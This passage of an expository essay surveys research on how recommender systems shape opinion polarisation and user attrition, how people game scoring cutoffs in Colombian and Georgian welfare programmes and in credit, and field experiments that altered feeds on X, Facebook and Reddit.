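*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users who average their original opinion, the opinions of people they know and the opinion of a creator whom the platform recommends. A "greedy" recommender picks the creator whose opinion is closest to the user's. The researchers proved that if users don't influence one another and creators never change their opinions, each user stays with one creator and moves steadily closer to that creator's opinion. As in the news example, the recommender and the user both narrow the gap between the user's opinion and the creator's, and users divide because the creators hold different opinions.

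Friends in different camps can limit how far apart their opinions move. Suppose the two news readers each weight their own opinion at 0.6, the other's at 0.2 and the recommended item at 0.2. At each step, the gap between their opinions becomes 0.4 times its old value plus 0.2, so it settles at 1/3 instead of 1. Two friends in the same camp would not have this moderating effect on each other.

Schüepp and colleagues also proved that when users stick with one creator, more influence from the network means less from recommendations. This is partly true by definition, because the weights on other people and on creators add up to 1. Their more useful result concerns a recommender that imitates the network by targeting the average opinion of everyone who can influence the user through at most d links. Setting d = 0 gives the greedy version.

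In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, the greedy recommender produced distinct clusters around creators. With d = 3, clustering fell sharply while satisfaction, measured by how close content was to users' opinions, stayed high. With d = 6, both clustering and satisfaction fell. When d is above 0, the recommender no longer simply minimises its users' mismatch, so in this model the platform reduces division by departing from the shared goal.

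### Polarisation that appears and fades

Users can also change who influences them. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulated 500 users with opinions from −1 to 1, each following about 15 others. Users shifted their opinions towards posts within 0.45 of their own and ignored the rest. They sometimes unfollowed someone they disagreed with and followed someone whose recommended post they agreed with.

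An opinion-based recommender offered the posts closest to a user's opinion. A structure-based one offered recent posts by people who shared many connections with the user. With either recommender, opinions could split into camps before the network did, or the network could lose the links between people who disagreed while opinions were still spread out.

The order depended mainly on how quickly users changed their opinions compared with how often they changed whom they followed. When neither process dominated, opinion-based recommendations made the network more likely to split first. In some runs where opinions changed quickly, these recommendations made it less likely to split first.

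Most runs that ended in consensus were polarised for a while. Suppose, for example, that ten users are at −0.25, ten are at 0.25 and one is at 0. Everyone sees every post but accepts only those within 0.45 of their own opinion. The two groups are 0.5 apart, so they ignore each other, but both listen to the user in the middle. If users move all the way to the average of the posts they accept, the gap shrinks to 0.455 and then to 0.413. The groups now accept each other's posts, and at the next step everyone meets at 0.

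Opinion-based recommendations made this temporary polarisation milder. Reposting made lasting polarisation more common. When the network split first, almost all runs without reposting still ended in consensus, but many runs with reposting ended in separate camps. Zhao and colleagues think reposts keep opinions from drifting together smoothly, so clusters of slow-moving users get stuck at different positions.

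Users divide here because of the assumed limit of 0.45. The opinion-based recommender and its users both reduce the distance between opinions and posts, so they share at least that goal. Users can also split under the structure-based recommender, which ignores opinions.

### When engagement rewards extreme opinions

A platform could try to avoid these outcomes by including polarisation in its own objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a platform that does so. It chooses recommendations to minimise a performance index, which adds up the following terms over all future time. For one user and one topic, z is now the opinion on a scale with 0 as neutral, and r is the recommendation:

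| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| −w_E × z × r | rewards engagement |
| w_P × z² | penalises polarised opinions |
| w_D × (z − z₀)² | penalises moving the user away from z₀, where the opinion would settle without recommendations |
| w_X × r² | penalises strong recommendations |
| w_C × (r − z)² | penalises content far from the user's current opinion |

With several users, the index also penalises differences between the recommendations that connected users receive.

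The index behaves well if the penalties outweigh the reward for engagement. For one user, this requires

w_P + w_D + w_C > (w_E + 2w_C)² / (4(w_X + w_C))

If w_P + w_D and w_X are both 1, the condition reduces to w_E < 2, whatever the value of w_C. To see why, let z₀ be 0 and the content match the opinion exactly, so that the terms add up to (2 − w_E)z². If w_E is 3, this sum is −z², so the platform gains when the user and the content become more extreme together.

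Mariano and Frasca constructed five examples of what can go wrong when the condition fails:

- The best policy lets an opinion grow without limit.
- The index has a lower limit that no policy can reach.
- The index ignores a combination of opinions that grows without limit.
- The platform can correct for users' original beliefs, but an opinion still grows without limit.
- No constant correction for those beliefs exists.

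In the example with an unreachable limit, the platform nearly cancels the user's tendency to return to neutral by showing content almost three times as extreme as the user's opinion. If the opinion returns at a rate h, the total cost is (−1 + h/2) times the square of the starting opinion. The platform can therefore always lower the cost by slowing the return a little more, but if it stops the return completely, the cost jumps to 0.

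These failures make opinions extreme but don't necessarily divide users. In an example with ten connected users, the average opinion on one topic grows without limit while the differences between users stay bounded. The failures are caused by an engagement reward that grows as opinions and content become more extreme. Users don't share the goal of minimising the index, because they follow their own rule for changing opinions. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) designs recommendation policies for the range in which the condition holds.

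### Users who stop coming

A recommender can divide its users without changing anyone's taste if one group gradually leaves. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a service on which a share p of users prefer popular items and the rest prefer niche ones. The recommender guesses each visitor's type from their features. Users visit more often after a correct guess and less often after a wrong one.

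The recommender learns from every visit, while users tolerate bad recommendations for some time. Shashidhar and colleagues therefore analyse the fast-algorithm regime, so they need to track only the visit rates of the two groups, a₁ for popular listeners and a₂ for niche listeners:

da₁/dt = p × a₁ × (2q₁ − 1)

da₂/dt = (1 − p) × a₂ × (2q₂ − 1)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each group that the recommender classifies correctly, and both rates stay between 0 and 1. A group's visits rise if the recommender classifies more than half of its members correctly.

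Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average features of the two groups. Niche visits fall if

p × a₁ × ⟨μ₁, μ₂⟩ > (1 − p) × a₂ × ‖μ₂‖²

The product ⟨μ₁, μ₂⟩ measures how similar the groups look to the recommender, after it has rescaled the features to fit its current visitors. The left side is the pressure from popular listeners' data to classify a typical niche listener as popular. The right side is the opposite pressure from niche listeners' own data. If the product is positive, solving for p gives the threshold

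p* = a₂‖μ₂‖² / (a₁⟨μ₁, μ₂⟩ + a₂‖μ₂‖²)

When p is above p*, popular listeners visit more and niche listeners visit less. The threshold p* also moves, but if p stays above it, the niche group eventually disappears and the popular group remains. When p is below p*, niche listeners visit more and the service can keep both groups, unless popular listeners are so few that the recommender misclassifies them instead. The two groups can't both disappear. If their average features point in opposite directions, so that the product is always clearly negative, both groups stay, whatever their sizes.

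The threshold p* falls as niche users leave. Suppose ⟨μ₁, μ₂⟩ is half of ‖μ₂‖² and both groups visit equally often. Then p* is 2/3, and a service with 60% popular listeners keeps its niche listeners. If a temporary fault halves niche visits, and the rescaling of features hardly changes, p* falls to 1/2. This is below 60%, so the niche group keeps shrinking even after the service fixes the fault.

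In their baseline simulation, Shashidhar and colleagues found that niche users left when the two groups were the same size, but both groups stayed when popular listeners made up 25% of users. They report a threshold of 0.35, although their formula gives about 0.46 at the starting visit rates with equal groups. Both values fit the two outcomes.

Early growth in visits from both groups does not guarantee that both will stay. In another run with equal groups, the threshold p* started at 0.532 and visits from both groups rose. The threshold then fell to 0.49, and the niche group began to leave.

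The researchers also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of users who listened mainly to niche items stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular ones. This fits the model, but niche listeners may also have left for other reasons, such as a small catalogue. When the researchers fitted the model to the data and simulated it, niche users left, as the theory predicted for the fitted values. Making the two groups' error rates more equal reduced the problem in simulations.

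The costs in this model are almost shared. If the recommender minimised the number of visitors it misclassified, both sides would lower the same quantity:

p × a₁ × (½ − q₁) + (1 − p) × a₂ × (½ − q₂)

It minimises a squared error, which is easier to analyse but can favour a different setting. Users become divided because one recommender serves both groups and learns only from those who still visit.

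Departures can also compound if newcomers resemble the users who remain. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) started with two groups of 496 and 504 users. Whenever someone left, each group's chance of supplying the replacement equalled its share of users. After 10,000 steps, the group of 504 had shrunk to 89.

Leaving one service does less harm if another one suits the user better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of users that divide their time among several services. Users move towards services that make fewer errors for them, and each service retrains on its current users. Both changes lower the total loss across all users, so users and services share the goal of reducing it.

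Suppose content is placed on a scale from 0 (news) to 1 (celebrities), and half the users like each extreme. Two services both offer a mix at 0.5, and each has half of each group. Everyone's mismatch is 0.125, and neither the users nor the algorithms gain by changing alone. But if one service moves slightly towards news, news fans spend more time on it and its retrained algorithm moves further. Celebrity fans go to the other service, and eventually everyone gets exactly what they like.

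Dean and colleagues proved that each group uses only one service in every asymptotically stable outcome, meaning one the system returns to after a small disturbance. This holds even though each group's loss is convex in a service's setting, because the total loss isn't convex when users' choices and the settings vary together. Under mild assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest total loss is one of the stable outcomes. Shared goals can therefore divide users in a way that serves them well, at least as measured by how accurately each service predicts what they want.

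### Whether the models assume their conclusions

These models may produce division because their designers built it in. The news recommender offers only extreme items, and Zhao and colleagues chose the limit of 0.45 after finding that limits near 0.4 tended to produce two camps. They also calculated the forces on users' opinions in several idealised populations and found almost no difference between random, structure-based and opinion-based recommendations. In their model, the recommender has more effect on how users divide than on whether they can.

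The objection is weaker against Dean and colleagues' result, which holds for many ways of updating and any convex, differentiable loss, and doesn't depend on a formula that pushes users apart.

Another response is to replace the opinion formula with language models. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) used them to simulate users who wrote posts and decided how far to change their stance after reading one. The recommender either added links between users or showed posts to people outside the author's network. Recommendations raised average polarisation and extremity by up to 0.12, on measures that can't exceed 1.

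This shows that the effect doesn't require a fixed equation, but it is limited evidence about people. The researchers told each simulated user how stubborn to be, gave it no memory of earlier posts and assumed that it accepted every suggested link. The language model's tendencies may also push opinions in a particular direction.

Most of the other models also assume that users let recommendations change them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less often once their opinion has moved too far from where it began. The platform benefits from clicks, while these users also value keeping their opinion, so the two sides' goals only partly overlap.

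Suppose a user with no friends on the platform gives a weight of 0.5 to their original opinion, 0.3 to their current one and 0.2 to each item they click on. If they start at 0 and always click on content at 1, their opinion settles at about 0.29. If they stop clicking, it returns to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh proved that when recommendations and friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original opinion, the probability of clicking falls to zero. Recommendations can then influence the user only through friends.

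Recommendations may change individual users' opinions without dividing the population. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite a model by Nicolas Lanzetti and colleagues in which individual opinions shift but their overall distribution can stay the same.

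## Evidence from poverty scores and loan applications

Gaming is easiest to detect when a score has a fixed cutoff. If people can push their scores across it, there will be too many cases on the favourable side and too few on the other. Governments that use scores to allocate aid have collected such data for decades, and Conger and colleagues fitted their model to a dataset from Colombia.

### The drop at 47

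In the 1990s, Colombia's municipalities carried out a Census of the Poor, known by its Spanish acronym SISBEN. Officials went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a questionnaire about housing, utilities, education, family and income. A computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, people with scores of 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance.

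*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that the method of gaming changed once officials knew the formula. At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify for aid, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, a sharp drop at exactly 47 appeared in the distribution of scores, and it grew until 2003.

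Camacho and Conover checked whether something other than cheating could explain the drop. The formula can't produce it, because the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers give a smooth distribution of scores. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but they found no drop at 47 when they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat. Municipalities also did not shift their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods.

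Much of the evidence implicates officials, although there are also stories of families hiding their belongings or borrowing children for the interview. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationwide, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47. Recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score.

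The drop was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, where cheating was presumably riskier. In the models' terms, the moving cost was mainly an official's risk of exposure, and the reward was votes.

In their 2010 draft, Camacho and Conover estimated that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, but a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues documented manipulation by individuals in the new census.

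### Fitting the model to the Colombian data

Conger and colleagues treated the cutoff as fixed at x = 47, because the government didn't change it while scores were shifting. This is an extreme case of the fast-population regime, in which only the population moves. They assumed that half of all families adapted and that these families' scores started from a normal distribution with mean 54 and variance 10, which was also the reference distribution. They subtracted the adapting half from the 1995 data and used the remainder as the fixed group.

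Adapting families tried to raise

f1(z, x) = 1 − q(z, x) − 0.06z, where q(z, x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(z − x)))

Here z is a family's score and 1 − q is its chance of qualifying for aid. The last term represents a general preference for lower scores. The moving cost was α = 0.1, and families didn't influence one another.

In the formula for a settled population, the preference for lower scores shifts the centre of the normal curve from 54 to 48. The cutoff then multiplies the density at each score by e^(10(1 − q)), which is about 22,000 well below 47 and close to 1 well above it. Together, these effects produce the drop in the density of adapting families, which at a score of 48 is about 1/1,700 of its value at 46.

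In the simulation, the Wasserstein-2 distance to the 1998 distribution shrank at a rate of 0.0114, close to the 0.01 that Conger and colleagues expected from their theorem. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the loss to make the 1998 distribution the endpoint. The simulation shows that the model can reproduce a sharp drop, not that the model predicts one. The rate is also in simulated time, and two years of data aren't enough to establish how many units of simulated time make up a year.

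The expected rate is itself doubtful. It equals αλ̃ − Λ1, and Conger and colleagues set Λ1 to zero. That is correct for the linear term in f1 but not for the logistic term, whose curvature has the size

4q(1 − q)|1 − 2q|

This reaches 4/(6√3), or about 0.385, and the curve bends upwards at a score of about 47.7, just above the cutoff. The moving-cost term, αλ̃, is 0.1/10 = 0.01. The curvature condition therefore fails by a wide margin, and the formula gives −0.375, so it provides no guarantee.

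A model with a moving cost large enough to meet the condition could not reproduce the sharp drop. With a cutoff this steep, the condition requires α to be above 3.85. The cutoff could then raise the density on its favourable side, relative to the other side, by a factor of at most e^(1/3.85), or about 1.3.

There is probably a simpler reason why the simulated rate was close to 0.01. Families started around 54, where the cutoff barely affects their chances. There they respond only to the linear preference and the moving cost, which together give a rate of exactly 0.01. If the theorem had applied, the population's loss, assuming it includes the moving cost, would have approached its final value at a rate of at least 0.02, but the actual rate was only 0.00995.

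Several assumptions also fit the Colombian records poorly:

- The drop at 47 kept growing after 1998, so the distribution that the model treats as its endpoint wasn't a steady state.
- Officials generally interviewed each household only once. The 1995 and 1998 data therefore mostly describe different families, while the model describes one population whose scores move.
- Simulated families pass through all the scores in between. An official who fills in a questionnaire can give 45,000 people a score of 31 at once.
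- Nearly all of the adapting half ends up below 47. Camacho and Conover's estimate of three million changed scores is about a sixth of the 18 million people in their urban data, and it covers the whole period up to 2003.

The subtraction that defines the fixed group is also questionable. It avoids negative numbers of families only if at least 47% of all scores in 1995 were between 48 and 60. In the 1993 national survey, half of respondents scored below 47. If the 1995 scores were similar, the subtraction would be valid only if almost nobody scored above 60.

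A better test would fit the model to data up to 1998 and then predict the distributions for the following years. The records Camacho and Conover used would make this possible.

### Simulated applicants with real loan data

The loan experiment by Conger and colleagues starts from real applications, but all the gaming in it is simulated. Each of the 1,000 applicants had eleven features. Those who should have been rejected could change only their age and the number of times they had been at least 90 days late with a payment, and those who deserved a loan changed nothing. The classifier could adjust how it used all eleven features, once for every 500 steps the applicants took.

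The researchers compared two patterns of influence between applicants, meant to represent people who exchange information about their applications. In the first, applicants always moved away from one another, with W = −|z|. In the second,

W = 4e^(−5|z|) − 2e^(−|z|/4)

so applicants pushed apart when they were closer than about 0.78 on the normalised scale and drew together when they were further apart. This made them move more like a swarm.

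The classifier's overall accuracy was similar in both cases, but its accuracy on applicants who should have been rejected differed:

| Classifier's initial decision on these applicants | Final accuracy, always pushing apart | Final accuracy, swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly rejected | 96% | 90% |
| Wrongly approved | 20% | 9% |

Of the applicants whom the classifier wrongly approved at the start, 80% still got a loan at the end when applicants always pushed apart, compared with 91% when they swarmed. Swarming also raised the share of initially rejected applicants who got a loan from 4% to 10%. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the classifier probably made fewer mistakes about applicants who deserved a loan. A lender that tracked only overall accuracy would miss this shift.

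The experiment gives little evidence about which pattern real applicants follow. Conger and colleagues chose the two alterable features because that pair gave the lowest classification loss, not because they are easy to change. Few people can alter their age or erase missed payments from a credit file. The convergence theorems also don't apply, because neither form of influence is convex.

### How quickly people respond to a rule

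In Colombia, the drop appeared within about a year of the formula's release. Other cases suggest that the delay depends largely on when people can next change what the algorithm records.

Georgia gives cash to poor households based on a welfare score, and the payment falls sharply above a score of 65,000. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, found that scores from households' first assessments were spread smoothly across this cutoff. A household that thought its score was wrong could request a new assessment after at least a year. About 10% of households just below the cutoff did so, compared with 30% just above it. Reassessments started by the agency showed no such jump at the cutoff. After the reassessments that households requested, scores bunched below the cutoff, where payments were higher.

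Here the families themselves gamed the assessment, mainly by selling or hiding livestock and other rural assets before the inspector came. They didn't underreport their land or housing quality, which are harder to conceal. The researchers conservatively estimated the cost at 25% of initial spending on the households they studied.

Officials can respond faster when they control the number themselves. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines public contracts in Colombia, where the cutoffs for simpler purchasing procedures rise each year with the minimum wage. Contract values cluster at the current year's cutoff, with no excess at the previous or following year's cutoff. The public bodies therefore adjusted within a year, although a contract's value is much easier to choose than a family's living conditions.

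People may not game a rule that comes too late for them to act on. In October 2014, the Colombian government announced a large student aid programme for low-income students who scored above 310 out of 500 on the national exam. Unlike later cohorts, these students couldn't have aimed for the cutoff, because they had taken the exam two months earlier, as *Boundary estimation in the regression-discontinuity design* (2025) points out.

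The fastest measured response comes from an experiment in Kenya. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a phone app that imitated digital lenders, which set credit limits based on how people use their phones. The app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if an algorithm guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, lists 1,557 participants.

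Each participant faced a new rule every week. Some saw the exact formula and sliders that showed how different behaviour would change the payment, while others knew only what the algorithm was designed to predict. Showing the formula reduced the performance of standard prediction rules by 23%. Participants must have responded within days, because each rule applied for only one week.

Björkegren and colleagues also measured how hard each behaviour was to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by Δ costs cΔ²/2, so a reward of β per unit leads to a change of β/c. They estimated c at about 0.035 cents for outgoing texts and 0.48 cents for outgoing calls. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

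With these estimates, they trained rules that anticipated the response, as a leader would. These rules performed only 9.3% worse when participants were shown the formula. This is the most direct field evidence that a platform can gain by planning for its users' reaction instead of retraining after it. However, the result depends on good estimates of the costs. Participants also had a simple explanation of the rule and a clear reward. Borrowers who have to work out a lender's formula from approvals and refusals would probably take longer to adapt.

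People may also respond before anyone has published a formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report them by 16% in a later survey. People apparently inferred from the question alone that owning one could count against them.

### When a higher score is not gaming

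These studies mostly concern changes that raise a person's chances without making them more suitable. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes an example from credit scoring. American credit scores have traditionally counted cards on which a person is only an authorised user, partly because lenders must consider accounts that spouses share. Companies therefore charge applicants to be added to a stranger's old, well-kept account. The applicant never receives a card and repays loans no more reliably than before, but the account's good history enters their credit record.

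Other ways of raising a score also improve what the score is meant to measure. According to *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), real improvements such as paying on time typically raise credit scores much more than renting a place on someone else's account does. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that such improvements shouldn't count as gaming, and that organisations can usually disclose a good deal about a scoring system without encouraging gaming. The Kenyan losses don't refute this, because sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income. They show how much can be lost through disclosure when the features are only signs of what the algorithm is meant to predict.

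It can also be unclear whether a person deserved the original score. In Georgia, the households that gamed the cutoff were somewhat poorer than others near it. Camacho and Conover note that if the Colombians whose scores fell were in need, the manipulation may have done some good. A model that labels every adapting user "should be rejected" excludes this possibility by assumption.

A credit score can even affect whether a borrower defaults, the outcome it is meant to predict. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, by Duarte and Fonseca, uses a rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. Borrowers whose inquiries fell just outside that window lost five points on average, although nothing else in their credit reports differed. Among those with earlier problems on their record, defaults over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points. There was no effect among borrowers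 with clean records.

Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit these defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts. A company that aimed only to separate people who default from people who don't would have no reason to limit them, because the defaults that a low score causes make the score look better.

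## Evidence from recommender platforms

When a platform stops ranking content by what users are likely to click on or watch, users should be worse off if they and the recommender have the same goals, and better off if their goals conflict. Researchers have tested this by changing people's feeds and asking them to rate what they see, mostly on the social network X (called Twitter until July 2023).

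The tests compare three ways of ordering a feed. *Engagement-based ranking* starts with the posts a user is most likely to click on, reply to or linger over. A *chronological* feed shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Ranking by *stated preference* orders posts by what users say they want to see.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One set was the first ten tweets in the user's engagement-based feed, and the other was the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users saw all the tweets in a mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

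Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first difference moves a typical tweet from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and the second moves it down to the 43rd. So the platform's goal roughly matched its users' wishes for most content but conflicted with them on politics.

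The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). They left readers feeling worse about the opposing party and slightly better about their own. Across all topics, readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's considered preferences may therefore be just as one-sided as their clicks. However, the simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.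 When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without pushing out tweets from the other side.

### Feeds that people design themselves

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds. These feeds overlapped with an engagement-maximising feed even less than random ones did, perhaps because participants chose news they thought they ought to read. They still included opposing views about as much as the engagement-maximising feed did, a more encouraging result than that of the simulation by Milli and colleagues.

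How researchers ask people about their preferences also affects whether people like the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described their wishes in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. Those who filled in a structured form were almost evenly split between their feed and the baseline. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people weight basic human values and ranked posts accordingly. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones.

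A Stanford-led study suggests one way such gaps arise. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026) that the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users and surveyed their values. X's algorithm tended to show people posts that clashed with those values. Such posts provoke angry replies, which lead the algorithm to show more of the same. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that the algorithm learns from these reactions because they are strong, even though they are fairly rare. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X had since cut its recommendations of anger-provoking posts roughly tenfold, so the finding may no longer hold.

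### Switching the algorithm on and off

Ratings of single posts can't show what a feed does to people over time. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept the feed they already had.

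People who switched on the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed with the chronological feed. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty, hostility towards the other party and well-being didn't change detectably.

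Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. A small sample can't explain this, because this part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other. Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is that people who switch the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

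This asymmetry is hard to explain with models that have a single steady state, in which a user's starting point eventually stops mattering. Under such a model, switching the algorithm off should in time undo the effects of switching it on. Seven weeks may have been too short for this to happen, or there may be several steady states, with the list of followed accounts keeping people in the one they reached first. The two groups may also have differed in unobserved ways, since the people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it.

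The result also changes how to interpret an earlier experiment. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't change detectably. The experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it couldn't detect lasting effects of having switched it on.

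### Changing what the algorithm promotes

A chronological feed changes many things at once, but in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how many posts participants saw that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which labelled these posts. The extension then moved them far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91%, and added more of them for another. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience.

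*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

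The table compares the field experiments. Degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a party, and SD means standard deviations.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, 1,206 people, 7 weeks | chronological to algorithmic | up 0.14 SD | views 0.12 SD more conservative, no change in party hostility |
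| Gauthier and colleagues, 3,759 people, 7 weeks | algorithmic to chronological | down 0.06 SD, not significant | none detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 727 people, 7 days | fewer hostile posts | no significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 529 people, 7 days | more hostile posts | no significant change | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
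| Stray and colleagues, 9,386 people, 6 months | five alternative rankings, pooled | minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

For comparison, the gap between Americans' feelings towards their own party and the other one has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

Stray and colleagues' polarisation result was significant only at the usual 5% level, and they tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at that level would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. But all five alternative rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the effect is consistent with what Piccardi and colleagues found. Stray and colleagues detected no effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support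 for partisan violence.

These experiments suggest that platforms could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss, although their estimates were imprecise. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group, which would be a large relative fall if it were real. The longer experiment provides better evidence, and in it people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook.

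The increase on X is more surprising. Many models assume that the algorithm is at or near its best response to its users, so any outside change should reduce what it optimises. Yet outsiders with a browser extension and no access to X's full stock of posts increased the time people spent on the site. If X wanted people to spend more time there, its ranking was not at its best response.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the alternative rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues point out that both rankings replaced political posts with content from accounts people didn't follow, and may have removed posts people valued. So the default feeds were serving some of their users' wishes, even while making users a little more hostile to each other.

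### Effects beyond one user's feed

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they therefore miss a second effect. People who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and this gradually changes the posts available to everyone, including people with chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because creators would then have a reason to post differently.

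Nobody has run that experiment on a whole platform, but *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving every user a chronological feed. In the simulation, users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts on average, although engagement rose in about a third of the months. The debate also split less sharply into camps, an effect visible only in the network as a whole. This could be consistent with the null results for individuals, since people can mix more without feeling warmer towards each other.

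In a controlled experiment reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), the audience also became more polarised and consumed more extreme content when the ranking both rewarded engagement and was personalised.

### The dispute over engagement as a measure of value

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, sets out the critics' case. People's fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike than their considered judgments, so they are easier to predict. An algorithm that learns to predict behaviour therefore learns mostly about those reactions. It then shows people more of what triggers these reactions and trains on their responses. Across millions of users, small biases can grow into unintended effects, such as hostility between groups.

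This can happen even without personalisation. Lerman cites MusicLab, an experiment in which participants chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became dominant, but they were different songs in groups that had started out identical. People's opinions of a song when they couldn't see its popularity were a poor guide to its success. Downloads therefore depended on early luck as well as quality.

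Lerman's argument fits the findings about political tweets, but it doesn't explain why ranking by stated preference didn't reduce hostility towards the other side. If fast reactions were the only cause, asking people to reflect should have reduced it, so political bias seems to be partly deliberate.

The best defence of engagement as a measure is that users can leave a platform that annoys them, so a platform that wants to keep them has to care about what they value. On this view, clicks are a poor measure only when they fail to predict whether people return. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mainly from 15 online platforms, who agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the results after two weeks and after two months supported the same decision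 95% of the time.

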